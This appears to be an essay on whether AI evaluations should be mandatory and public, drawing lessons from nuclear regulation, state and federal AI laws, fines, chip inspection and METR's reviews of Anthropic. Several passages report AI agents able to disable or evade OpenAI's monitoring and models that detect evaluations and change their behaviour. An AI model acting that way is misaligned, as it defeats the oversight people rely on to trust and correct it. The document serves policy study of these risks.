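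The state's evidence comes partly from OpenAI's own disclosures. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta cites the company's reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that investigated and published less would have been harder to sue. SB 53 partly offsets this advantage by requiring some disclosures.

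Consumer law has other limits as a safety tool. It works best on specific statements of fact, and a court may dismiss words like "robust" as ordinary advertising. A company can usually change a promise about its future conduct if it does so openly. Heavy penalties for broken promises also give companies a reason to promise less. Above all, these cases usually begin after something has gone wrong.

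### The federal government

No federal statute requires frontier developers to evaluate their models. President Trump's June 2026 order kept pre-release government testing voluntary and ruled out licensing.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. These controls let the department require a licence before a company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners, which is very disruptive for a service with customers worldwide. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice.

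The NRC publishes the conditions that a reactor must meet and most of its inspectors' findings. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, so outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass or whether the government treats every company alike. Testing is officially voluntary, but a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic may not feel free to refuse.

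Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to replace this with a statute, and none had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer reported that day. They would also leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much they would require of developers:

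- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

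Schiff's bill comes closest to a reactor licence. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would be more like the NRC's resident inspectors, who can see work in progress instead of waiting for a company's report.

### Are the fines large enough?

The writer Benjamin Todd estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year by July 2026, an average of about $137 million a day for each company. At that rate, a company earns California's maximum fine of $1 million in about 10 minutes, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois can each impose for a repeat violation in about half an hour. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and even a company just above that threshold earns $1 million in less than a day.

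Europe's limit is much higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or about 11 days' revenue. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion that year, the limit would be $1.5 billion. Using the previous year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If a company's turnover had since grown from $10 billion to $50 billion, the limit would be $300 million, or about two days of its current revenue.

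A fine deters a breach only if the expected fine at least matches the gain. Suppose a company earning $137 million a day skips a promised test to release a model a week early, and this raises that week's revenue by 5 per cent, or about $48 million. A $1 million fine, even if it were certain, would still leave the company $47 million ahead. A $1.5 billion fine would deter it if the chance of paying were above about 3 per cent, and a $300 million fine if the chance were above 16 per cent. But the Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a first offender would probably pay much less than the maximum.

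The state fines may still be large enough to enforce some duties. Publishing a framework costs a big company very little, so even a small penalty and some bad publicity can make compliance worthwhile. But California's limit of $1 million per violation also applies when a company releases a model that its own framework required it to hold back, and the gain from doing so could be very large. A prosecutor might prove several violations, but it would take 48 to offset the gain from releasing that one week early.

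Losing access to a model can cost a company far more than these fines. Anthropic's two models were unavailable for 19 days. A company with average revenue of $137 million a day would lose about $260 million if its revenue fell by a tenth for that long. That is a serious deterrent, but a company can respond to it only if it knows what would trigger such an order, and the administration has not published a standard.

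## Is AI enough like nuclear technology for the lessons to apply?

Some lessons of the nuclear record depend on the properties of uranium and plutonium. Both are scarce, inspectors can weigh them, and a speck of dust can reveal a secret plant. Other lessons depend on how people and institutions behave. Operators who inspect themselves overlook problems, commercial pressure encourages shortcuts, and regulators can end up serving the companies they regulate. AI companies could behave like TEPCO even if AI is nothing like plutonium, so each lesson has to be tested separately.

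The comparison is popular, and people use it to argue both for restraining AI and for speeding it up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested AI equivalents of both the IAEA and the NRC. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that in 2024 a US congressional commission called for a programme to race to advanced AI, modelled on the one that built the first atomic bombs.

### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

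Hatz found the 43 works in her review by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, and then following up reference lists. She kept only English-language works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI. They cover four problem areas:

1. The early years of a new technology. Several authors study the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing an attempt to preserve American dominance.
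2. International security. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, adapt the idea of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres.
3. International institutions and agreements, including proposals for an IAEA for AI.
4. Domestic safety regulation. Some authors borrow a principle from reactor regulation called "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that certain risks are below a set limit.

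Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Scholars draw on it for concepts such as deterrence and for warnings about approaches that are likely to fail. They also use it to persuade people to consider radical proposals, since governments once took equally radical ones seriously.

That seems right, but her selection rules favour that conclusion, because writers who thought nuclear history had nothing to teach would probably not have based recommendations on it. Knowing why the Baruch Plan failed may stop a government from repeating the failure, but it doesn't show whether compulsory inspections of AI companies would work.

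### The objections

AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI is useful in almost every industry and is not itself a weapon. Klyman and Piliero add in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use. By contrast, an AI model that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

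Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology was never so clear. She writes that most proliferation crises were disputes about where that line lay. India's 1974 nuclear test, which India called a peaceful explosion, supports her. France has also extracted plutonium for decades to make fuel for power stations, contrary to Klyman and Piliero's claim that extracting it has no peaceful purpose.

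Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and only two built by governments. This difference badly weakens comparisons with the Manhattan Project. It matters much less for comparisons with reactor safety, because private companies such as TEPCO and the Philadelphia Electric Company also ran reactors.

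The ease of copying AI models is a harder problem for the comparison, and nothing in the nuclear record resolves it. Moving a reactor across a border takes a large operation that intelligence agencies can notice. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and the release cannot be undone. Users can also cheaply remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further.

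People also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, while Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do. AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems, so some of the danger is no longer hypothetical, though these break-ins were much less serious than a catastrophe.

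Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the bomb from spreading. Several people involved at the time doubted that anyone could stop it, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build. A safety regulator doesn't need to settle whether a technology could cause extinction. The NRC regulates reactors because a meltdown could contaminate a region.

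Horowitz and Kahn also argue that the bomb's value arrived all at once, while AI's rises gradually. Even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, so a treaty can forbid a country's first bomb. It is much less obvious where to draw a line for AI. A law can easily set a threshold such as 10²⁵ training operations, but nothing in particular happens to a model when its training passes that number. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might be an exception, because it could give its creator a lasting lead, but they call the idea unproven.

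Most of these critics want other models for governing AI. Afina and Lewis suggest a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration and a scientific panel like the one on climate change. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, which released its first assessment in July 2026. Klyman and Piliero would limit conduct more than technology, for example by having countries notify one another before large training runs.

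In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to start a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither includes verification or enforcement.

People can reject the nuclear comparison and still support binding rules. American drug companies must test a new medicine and get approval before selling it, so a similar system for AI would be stricter than any AI law now in force.

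### An IAEA for AI

Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, have all cited the IAEA as a model. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, wants the UN to have technical staff who can examine AI companies' work, much as IAEA inspectors work inside nuclear plants. British and American government bodies test frontier models under voluntary agreements, and he asks why the other 191 countries shouldn't have the same assurance. He also notes that in June 2026 the US government alone decided to suspend Anthropic's most capable model and then to release it to about 100 American institutions.

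The IAEA's binding powers apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards, and they choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. The United States and China, which have most of the world's computing power, hold a similar position in AI. An IAEA for AI would need the right to inspect them, which the real IAEA has never had over the nuclear powers. The inspections that the United States and Russia carried out on each other's missiles under New START may be a closer precedent.

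Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, think that critics of the nuclear analogy dwell too much on technical differences. They draw their main lesson from the IAEA's combination of technical skill and political independence. In 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, although the United States insisted there was one. An AI agency would need the same independence, but this would not guarantee access, since the IAEA's inspectors were later unable to enter Iran's bombed sites.

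### Computing hardware as the thing to inspect

Backovsky and Bryson also point out that software runs on physical machines. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) makes the fuller case for this approach. Training an advanced model takes many chips, which can be counted and are hard to hide in large numbers. Very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them.

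Chips may be easier to control than uranium. Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that manufacturers could build security features into them, such as a limit on how many chips can work together.

Horowitz and Kahn doubt that such controls can last. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Controls can still delay a rival, which may be very valuable if governments use the time.

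In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that hardware inspection would fail first at finding chips that already exist. Inspectors could watch chips in a known data centre and, in the worst case, cut the power. They could also follow new chips from the few factories that make them. But of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and located the data centres for just 15 per cent of the total, though it used public sources and searched only for large sites.

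Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieved 40 per cent of that, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a month and California's 10²⁶ in under ten months.

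Inspectors would have other ways to find such a site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes interviews with data centre technicians, sting operations and monitoring of the black market. It would also track chips through their built-in software, though it acknowledges that a determined government could defeat this tracking.

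The task gets harder as algorithms improve. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a dangerous model may then need fewer chips. If a model needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year, 10,000 will be enough in a little over three years. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so someone who steals the weights doesn't need a large data centre. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel.

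### Counting plutonium and measuring a model

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium can be in only one place at a time. If a thief takes 8 kilograms from a store, the store is 8 kilograms short. But a thief can copy an AI model's weights and leave the originals in place, so an inspector who checked the company's files would find nothing missing.

AI capabilities are also harder to measure than nuclear material. Physicists can say roughly how many kilograms of plutonium a bomb requires, but nobody has a comparable unit for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. A model may also score low only because the testers used the wrong test.

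Chips resemble plutonium in that inspectors can count them and seal them in place. But their owner can break an agreement without moving them, by using them for a forbidden training run. Centrifuges pose a similar problem because they can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. Inspectors therefore sample what the centrifuges produce. In January 2023 they found particles at Iran's Fordow plant enriched to nearly 84 per cent, although Iran had declared a level of 60 per cent.

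An AI inspector would need some equivalent of that sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a data centre, as evidence of what the chips were doing. Inspectors would still have to determine whether the computing was allowed.

### Licensing a reactor and licensing a model

A reactor licence covers one plant, built to a design that the regulator has studied. The operator may make minor changes on its own but needs the NRC's approval for changes that could significantly affect safety. Reactors also deteriorate, as the corroded lid at Davis-Besse showed, so the NRC keeps inspecting them after licensing them.

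A model can change much faster than a reactor. Its developer may update it every few weeks, and customers connect it to new tools. A licence for one tested version would soon be out of date, but a full review of every update would be unworkable. Under a compromise based on the NRC's rule on changes, a developer could make small updates freely but would need a new review after, say, a large amount of extra training. Deciding what counts as small would be harder than for a reactor, because engineers can usually predict what a new pump will do.

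Where the model runs also matters. If it runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can correct or withdraw it, and a regulator can order the developer to do so. Once the weights are public, revoking the licence would achieve little. The regulator would have to decide before release, and assume that somebody will strip out the safeguards. Canada faced something similar after 1974, when it could stop helping India but could not take back the CIRUS reactor.

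### The lessons that survive

The most useful lesson about nuclear material is that a supply bottleneck gives governments time. This lesson applies to chips as long as dangerous models need a great many of them. The methods of accounting for nuclear material don't transfer to the models themselves.

The lesson of Iraq applies to AI because it concerns where inspectors may look. A rule that covers only models on the market would miss unreleased ones, much as inspectors missed what Iraq had not declared.

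Self-inspection creates the same conflict of interest in AI as in nuclear power. An AI company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model may have to postpone a launch, just as reporting cracks would have delayed TEPCO's restarts. Some AI companies have postponed launches, but outsiders can't tell how often a company has found a problem and released the model anyway.

Commercial pressure is probably stronger in AI, because a company that delays a model can lose customers to a rival. Few American utilities faced that risk when they founded INPO.

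Regulatory capture could also be worse for AI. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable said that policymakers often do not understand current AI models well enough to write precise rules, so they may have to rely on the companies, as Japan's nuclear regulators did. The three main AI bills in Congress would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business, much as Japan's NISA sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

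## Should AI evaluations be mandatory and public from the outset?

The argument that AI evaluations should be mandatory and public from the outset depends on four premises:

1. Commitments that nobody checks give way under competition.
2. Binding rules are harder to add once an industry has grown.
3. Evaluations can reveal dangerous abilities in time for someone to act.
4. Publishing the results lets other people check them.

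The first premise is the most widely held. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also thinks the companies' own promises are not enough. But some promises have held without inspectors, including the flu researchers' pause of 2012, and OpenAI shelved a finished model in September 2026 though no law required it to. The premise is most likely to hold where a company would gain by breaking a promise and nobody would notice. Evaluations fit that description fairly well, because a company that quietly shortens a test saves time and outsiders can't tell.

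Early nuclear diplomacy gives some support to the second premise. Hatz reports that the researchers Zaidi and Dafoe think the atomic bomb opened a brief period, from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously considered proposals they would normally have dismissed. American reactor rules also support the premise, because the NRC must normally show that a new requirement for existing plants is worth its cost. However, Japan and the United States both imposed major new rules after their nuclear industries had become large and established, though it took a meltdown in each case.

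Waiting for an accident before regulating is a poor plan if the first one could be enormous, because a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to pass a law. Wildeford gives an example of a law that followed a smaller disaster. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law in response to the 1911 collapse of the Austin Dam, which killed 78 people.

AI developers hold the third premise, since their safety frameworks rely on tests to catch a dangerous ability before it does harm. The physicist Steven Koonin doubts it, arguing in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that making safety tests a condition of release is unlikely to work because the risks are too broad, people can use a model in too many ways, and the technology changes too fast.

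Ajeya Cotra, who works for the evaluation group METR, has called for far more concrete evidence about how fast AI is speeding up its own development. Her position is close to the fourth premise. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replies that rivals would learn how to go faster from some of that evidence.

The third premise matters most. If it is false, the other three only support a compulsory and well-publicised test that doesn't work.

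### What happened in 1946

The United States tried to bring nuclear technology under international control almost from the outset. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-in-command. A panel led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, did most of the work. Its most influential member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

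The panel first considered letting each country run its own nuclear plants, making it promise not to build bombs, and sending inspectors to check. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published that March, rejected this because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, so an inspector who found one would still have to guess what its owner intended. The inspectors would also need to know as much as the engineers they were checking, and few talented scientists would want to spend their careers as policemen. Finally, countries would rush to build "peaceful" plants for fear that their rivals would convert theirs first.

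The panel therefore proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous work, including uranium mines and the plants that made material for bombs. Countries could still run safer facilities, such as small research reactors, under licence. This would make cheating much easier to recognise. If no country may have an enrichment plant, finding one proves a breach, whatever its owner says it is for. The authority's staff would know what to look for because they would be doing the same work. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that none could gain too much by seizing those on its own soil.

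President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to ban and destroy all atomic bombs first and settle the controls afterwards, and he refused to give up the veto.

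Each proposal left one side exposed. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs in exchange for a promise it couldn't yet check. Neither side did much to build trust. Stalin had spies in the American programme and was racing to build a bomb, and the United States exploded two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. Hatz lists sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics among the other reasons why support for the plan faded.

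In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. The talks had stalled by 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Early control was therefore conceivable, and the United States, then the only country with the bomb, had proposed it. But the Soviet Union was behind and had good reason to refuse a deal that would stop it from catching up, and Stalin might have refused any version.

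Early control succeeded inside the United States. In August 1946 Congress gave the federal government a monopoly on nuclear material and the plants that made it. When Congress let private companies own reactors in 1954, it required them to have licences, so licensing was in place before the industry existed. American AI companies have grown without a licensing requirement, and the two largest developers already earn tens of billions of dollars a year. For them, evaluations required "from the outset" can now only mean evaluations required before the next generation of models.

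### How a mandatory evaluation could work

The EU already requires developers to test their riskiest models. Since 2023 China has required generative AI services for the public to pass a security assessment and register with its internet regulator before launch, and officials test the models' answers. A system designed to catch dangerous abilities might work as follows:

1. The duty to test begins when a training run passes a set amount of computing. It applies again before the company's staff start using the model widely, before public release, and after any large update.
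2. The regulator picks the testers and pays them from a levy on developers, so that a company can't choose a lenient one.
3. The testers try the model with its safeguards off, to measure what it can do, and then with them on, to see whether they hold. They can also read internal test results and question staff.
4. The regulator decides in advance which results would require stronger protection and which would rule out release.
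5. The regulator publishes the conclusion, the methods and the margin of error. It withholds the test questions and anything that would help an attacker.
6. The regulator can delay, restrict or withdraw a model. It has to decide by a deadline, and the company can appeal to a court.

Testing has to begin before release because a model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal it, or the developer could use it to build an even more capable one. METR's *Updates* lists a January 2025 article on why testing before deployment is not an adequate way to manage AI risk.

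Good access includes information that helps testers interpret the results. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist about things that might have made the results misleading. A tester who sees only final answers may not notice that a model is guessing, or that it learned the questions in training.

The government can currently delay a release in some cases, but it has no published rules for doing so. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the government had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" until 9 July 2026 so that it could assess the model.

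An applicant for a reactor licence, by contrast, has to prove that the plant is safe. The company submits a long safety analysis, and NRC staff question it. An independent committee of experts also reviews the application, and members of the public can ask for a hearing. If nobody knows whether a pump would survive an earthquake, the company has to find out before it gets a licence. In a system that allows release unless testers find a danger, the same uncertainty would not prevent release.

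An AI developer could not prove that its model has no dangerous abilities. A regulator could still require it to make a case that release is acceptably safe, using test results and evidence about its safeguards and how it would detect misuse. Judging the whole case would be harder than marking a test, and the regulator would need staff who could tell a weak argument from a strong one.

American regulation of medical devices offers another model. Makers have to show that a device is safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of its decisions and can withdraw a device from the market. The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025, according to Rost. A maker can also get a plan for future changes approved in advance, so it doesn't need a new review for each one. AI developers could use something similar for routine updates. But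 most of these devices do one narrow job, such as reading a type of scan, and none used generative AI. A general-purpose model has far more uses to check.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. These reviews are the best evidence so far of what outside evaluators can learn when a company invites them in.

Anthropic's February report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but not with how Anthropic had reached it. METR thought the company had relied too much on a small and poorly framed staff survey. Much of the other evidence was not public.

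The next report, in August, dealt with a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself, which SiliconANGLE describes as double the pace of progress before AI began to speed up the work. In the public version, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

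In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall pace. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that the company said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do about them. METR's review may not have caused the announcement, since Anthropic was already planning its own analysis.

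So an outsider with access to both versions found that the public one was too reassuring, which nobody could have discovered from the public version alone.

METR had unusually good access. From 12 August to 29 October it could see test scores for unreleased models and data on how Anthropic trained them, and it held about 15 interviews with staff. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse requests and refused a few, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

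METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks that are easy to grade. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's only protection was the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

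The redactions matter because people disagree about the published evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that one unusually large training run distorts the published scores, and that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast once he allows for this. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the higher figure more seriously. Outsiders can't settle this, so they have to decide how much to trust METR.

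McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but the company decided what to redact and had a commercial interest in that decision. Under a mandatory system, a regulator could hear the company's reasons, read the full text and decide what to publish.

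Anthropic has not always used this power. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the October review altogether, but it made no redactions. A year earlier, METR reviewed a pilot report and found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. In both cases the result depended on Anthropic's goodwill.

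METR is more independent than a paid auditor, but not completely independent. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered a job to one of the assessment's authors during the project. The author declined, and METR now requires anyone in that position to step aside. METR also admits that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies. The NRC has similar problems with engineers who move to the industry, but it doesn't need a power company's permission to enter a plant.

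METR's review also came late. Anthropic published its risk report in mid-August, and METR responded 12 weeks later. In between, METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. If a review takes longer than the company needs to build its next model, it can correct the public record but can do little to guide a release.

Outside evaluators have been more directly useful in finding faults that a company can fix. In October 2026 METR reported that two researchers had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid detection, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors this stage for all its most capable models.

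### What a test can miss

If testers fail to get a model to do something dangerous, that doesn't prove it can't, because they may not have tried hard enough.

Some simple arithmetic shows how easily they could miss a rare success. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 1 attempt out of 1,000. If testers try 300 times, the chance that every attempt fails is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

The testers would therefore miss the ability about three times out of four. If criminals later made 10,000 attempts, they could expect about 10 successes. The testers would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one success. That gets expensive if each attempt takes the model hours and an expert has to grade it. The calculation assumes that the testers are as good at getting results from the model as the criminals are.

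Even measuring what a model can plainly do has become difficult. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a range from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. By November 2026, METR was warning that the abilities relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

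Rost notes that recent models can also detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently under test, because engineers had programmed them to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The nearest equivalent for AI is to watch how models behave in real use, so oversight can't rely only on testing before release.

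These limits make a pass much weaker evidence than a fail. If a model helps a tester plan a biological attack, the developer has a problem whatever the other tests found. If it doesn't, the developer has only learned that those testers couldn't make it help. A law should treat the two results differently and, in particular, should not let a company use a pass as a defence if its model later does harm.

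This answers part of Koonin's objection. No set of tests could cover every use of a general-purpose model, but a regulator could still look for a few grave dangers and stop a model that plainly posed one. Koonin's point that a national rule can't control developers in other countries is stronger.

### Fixing the wrong test in law

If a legislature had written tests into law in 2024, today's models would probably pass them easily. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, states that by August 2026 even Anthropic's best tests of whether its models could do research tasks were no longer very informative, because the models were scoring near the maximum.

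Nuclear regulators have made a similar mistake. In 1974 the American rules began to specify how companies must calculate whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work. Companies had to assume, for example, that the fuel would give off 20 per cent more heat after a shutdown than the standard estimate. Later experiments showed that the required methods were far too pessimistic, but the NRC did not change the rule to allow realistic ones until 1988. That error was on the side of caution, whereas an outdated AI test would more likely pass models that it should fail.

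The usual remedy is for the law to name the dangers and let the regulator update the tests. This avoids writing a bad test into law, but it gives the regulator a lot of discretion, and companies will lobby to influence how that discretion is used. Official tests can also encourage companies to do only what the tests require, as Japan's nuclear operators have done under the rules introduced after Fukushima.

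### How much should the public see?

Publishing a test's questions could ruin the test, because a developer could train its next model on them. Publishing the details of a successful attack could help criminals repeat it. But neither risk justifies hiding whether the model passed, who tested it, how long the testers had, or how uncertain they were. The NRC draws a similar line in its inspection reports.

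Confidentiality can also help testers get better information. Krawec suggests that AI companies could privately declare the hardware in their data centres to a central authority, as governments declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. A company might be more willing to report honestly if its rivals couldn't read the declaration. But the authority would need the power to demand it and would have to compare it with other sources.

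The public would then depend on the regulator being honest and competent. The regulator could reduce that dependence by letting a second group of experts see the full evidence and publish their own opinion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest within the company, could already do something similar by requesting an outside review of the risk reports. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request one for the August report.

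### The cost of caution

Critics of the NRC say it has made nuclear power safe partly by making it too expensive to build. NuScale spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application for a small reactor design. The NRC accepted the application for review in March 2017 and certified the design in January 2023. Applicants also pay about $300 an hour for the NRC's time.

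A regulator has strong reasons to be slow. If a reactor melts down, people blame the officials who licensed it, but almost nobody blames them for a reactor that no one built. Yet utilities that couldn't get nuclear power often burned coal instead, and coal smoke has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear accidents have. Politicians from both parties have accepted some of this criticism. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

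But the NRC isn't responsible for all the cost. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate, and opened seven years late. The builders started construction before finishing the detailed design, the workforce had little experience of building reactors, and the main contractor went bankrupt in 2017.

A delay of several years would be much worse for an AI model than for a reactor, because the model would be obsolete by the time it was approved. A delay of a month is more manageable. Suppose a company earns $137 million a day, and a new model would raise that by 5 per cent. Waiting 30 days would cost it about $205 million, which it could reduce by giving testers access before training ended. Other people might lose more, including patients, who can't get the time back. Koonin lists better cancer diagnosis and faster drug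 development among the benefits that restraint would delay.

A firm deadline would therefore limit the burden more than weaker tests would. But if a regulator has too few staff, the deadline could let models pass unexamined. The computing threshold also spares small companies that couldn't afford the process and are unlikely to build the most dangerous models.

### Should voluntary practice come first?

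Wildeford, writing during the Paris AI summit in February 2025, thinks voluntary commitments are a good place to start. In his view, companies should try a safety practice first, and governments should make it law once they know it works. A common practice can also become enforceable without a new law, because courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with others in its industry. He warns that badly designed rules can backfire, citing American environmental reviews, which can delay clean energy projects for years.

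He cites aviation as an industry that moved gradually from voluntary standards to law, but its early history fits his argument less well than he suggests. The United States began to license pilots and certify aircraft under a binding 1926 law, before most of the industry's growth. American airlines carried only about 6,000 passengers that year. The industry had asked for the law because it thought people would not fly until the government made flying safer.

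Biology gives his view more support. The precautions that scientists agreed on at Asilomar became a condition of federal grants the following year. DNA suppliers agreed on a common screening protocol, but the American government took another 17 years to back screening with tests and penalties, and then only for people with federal funding.

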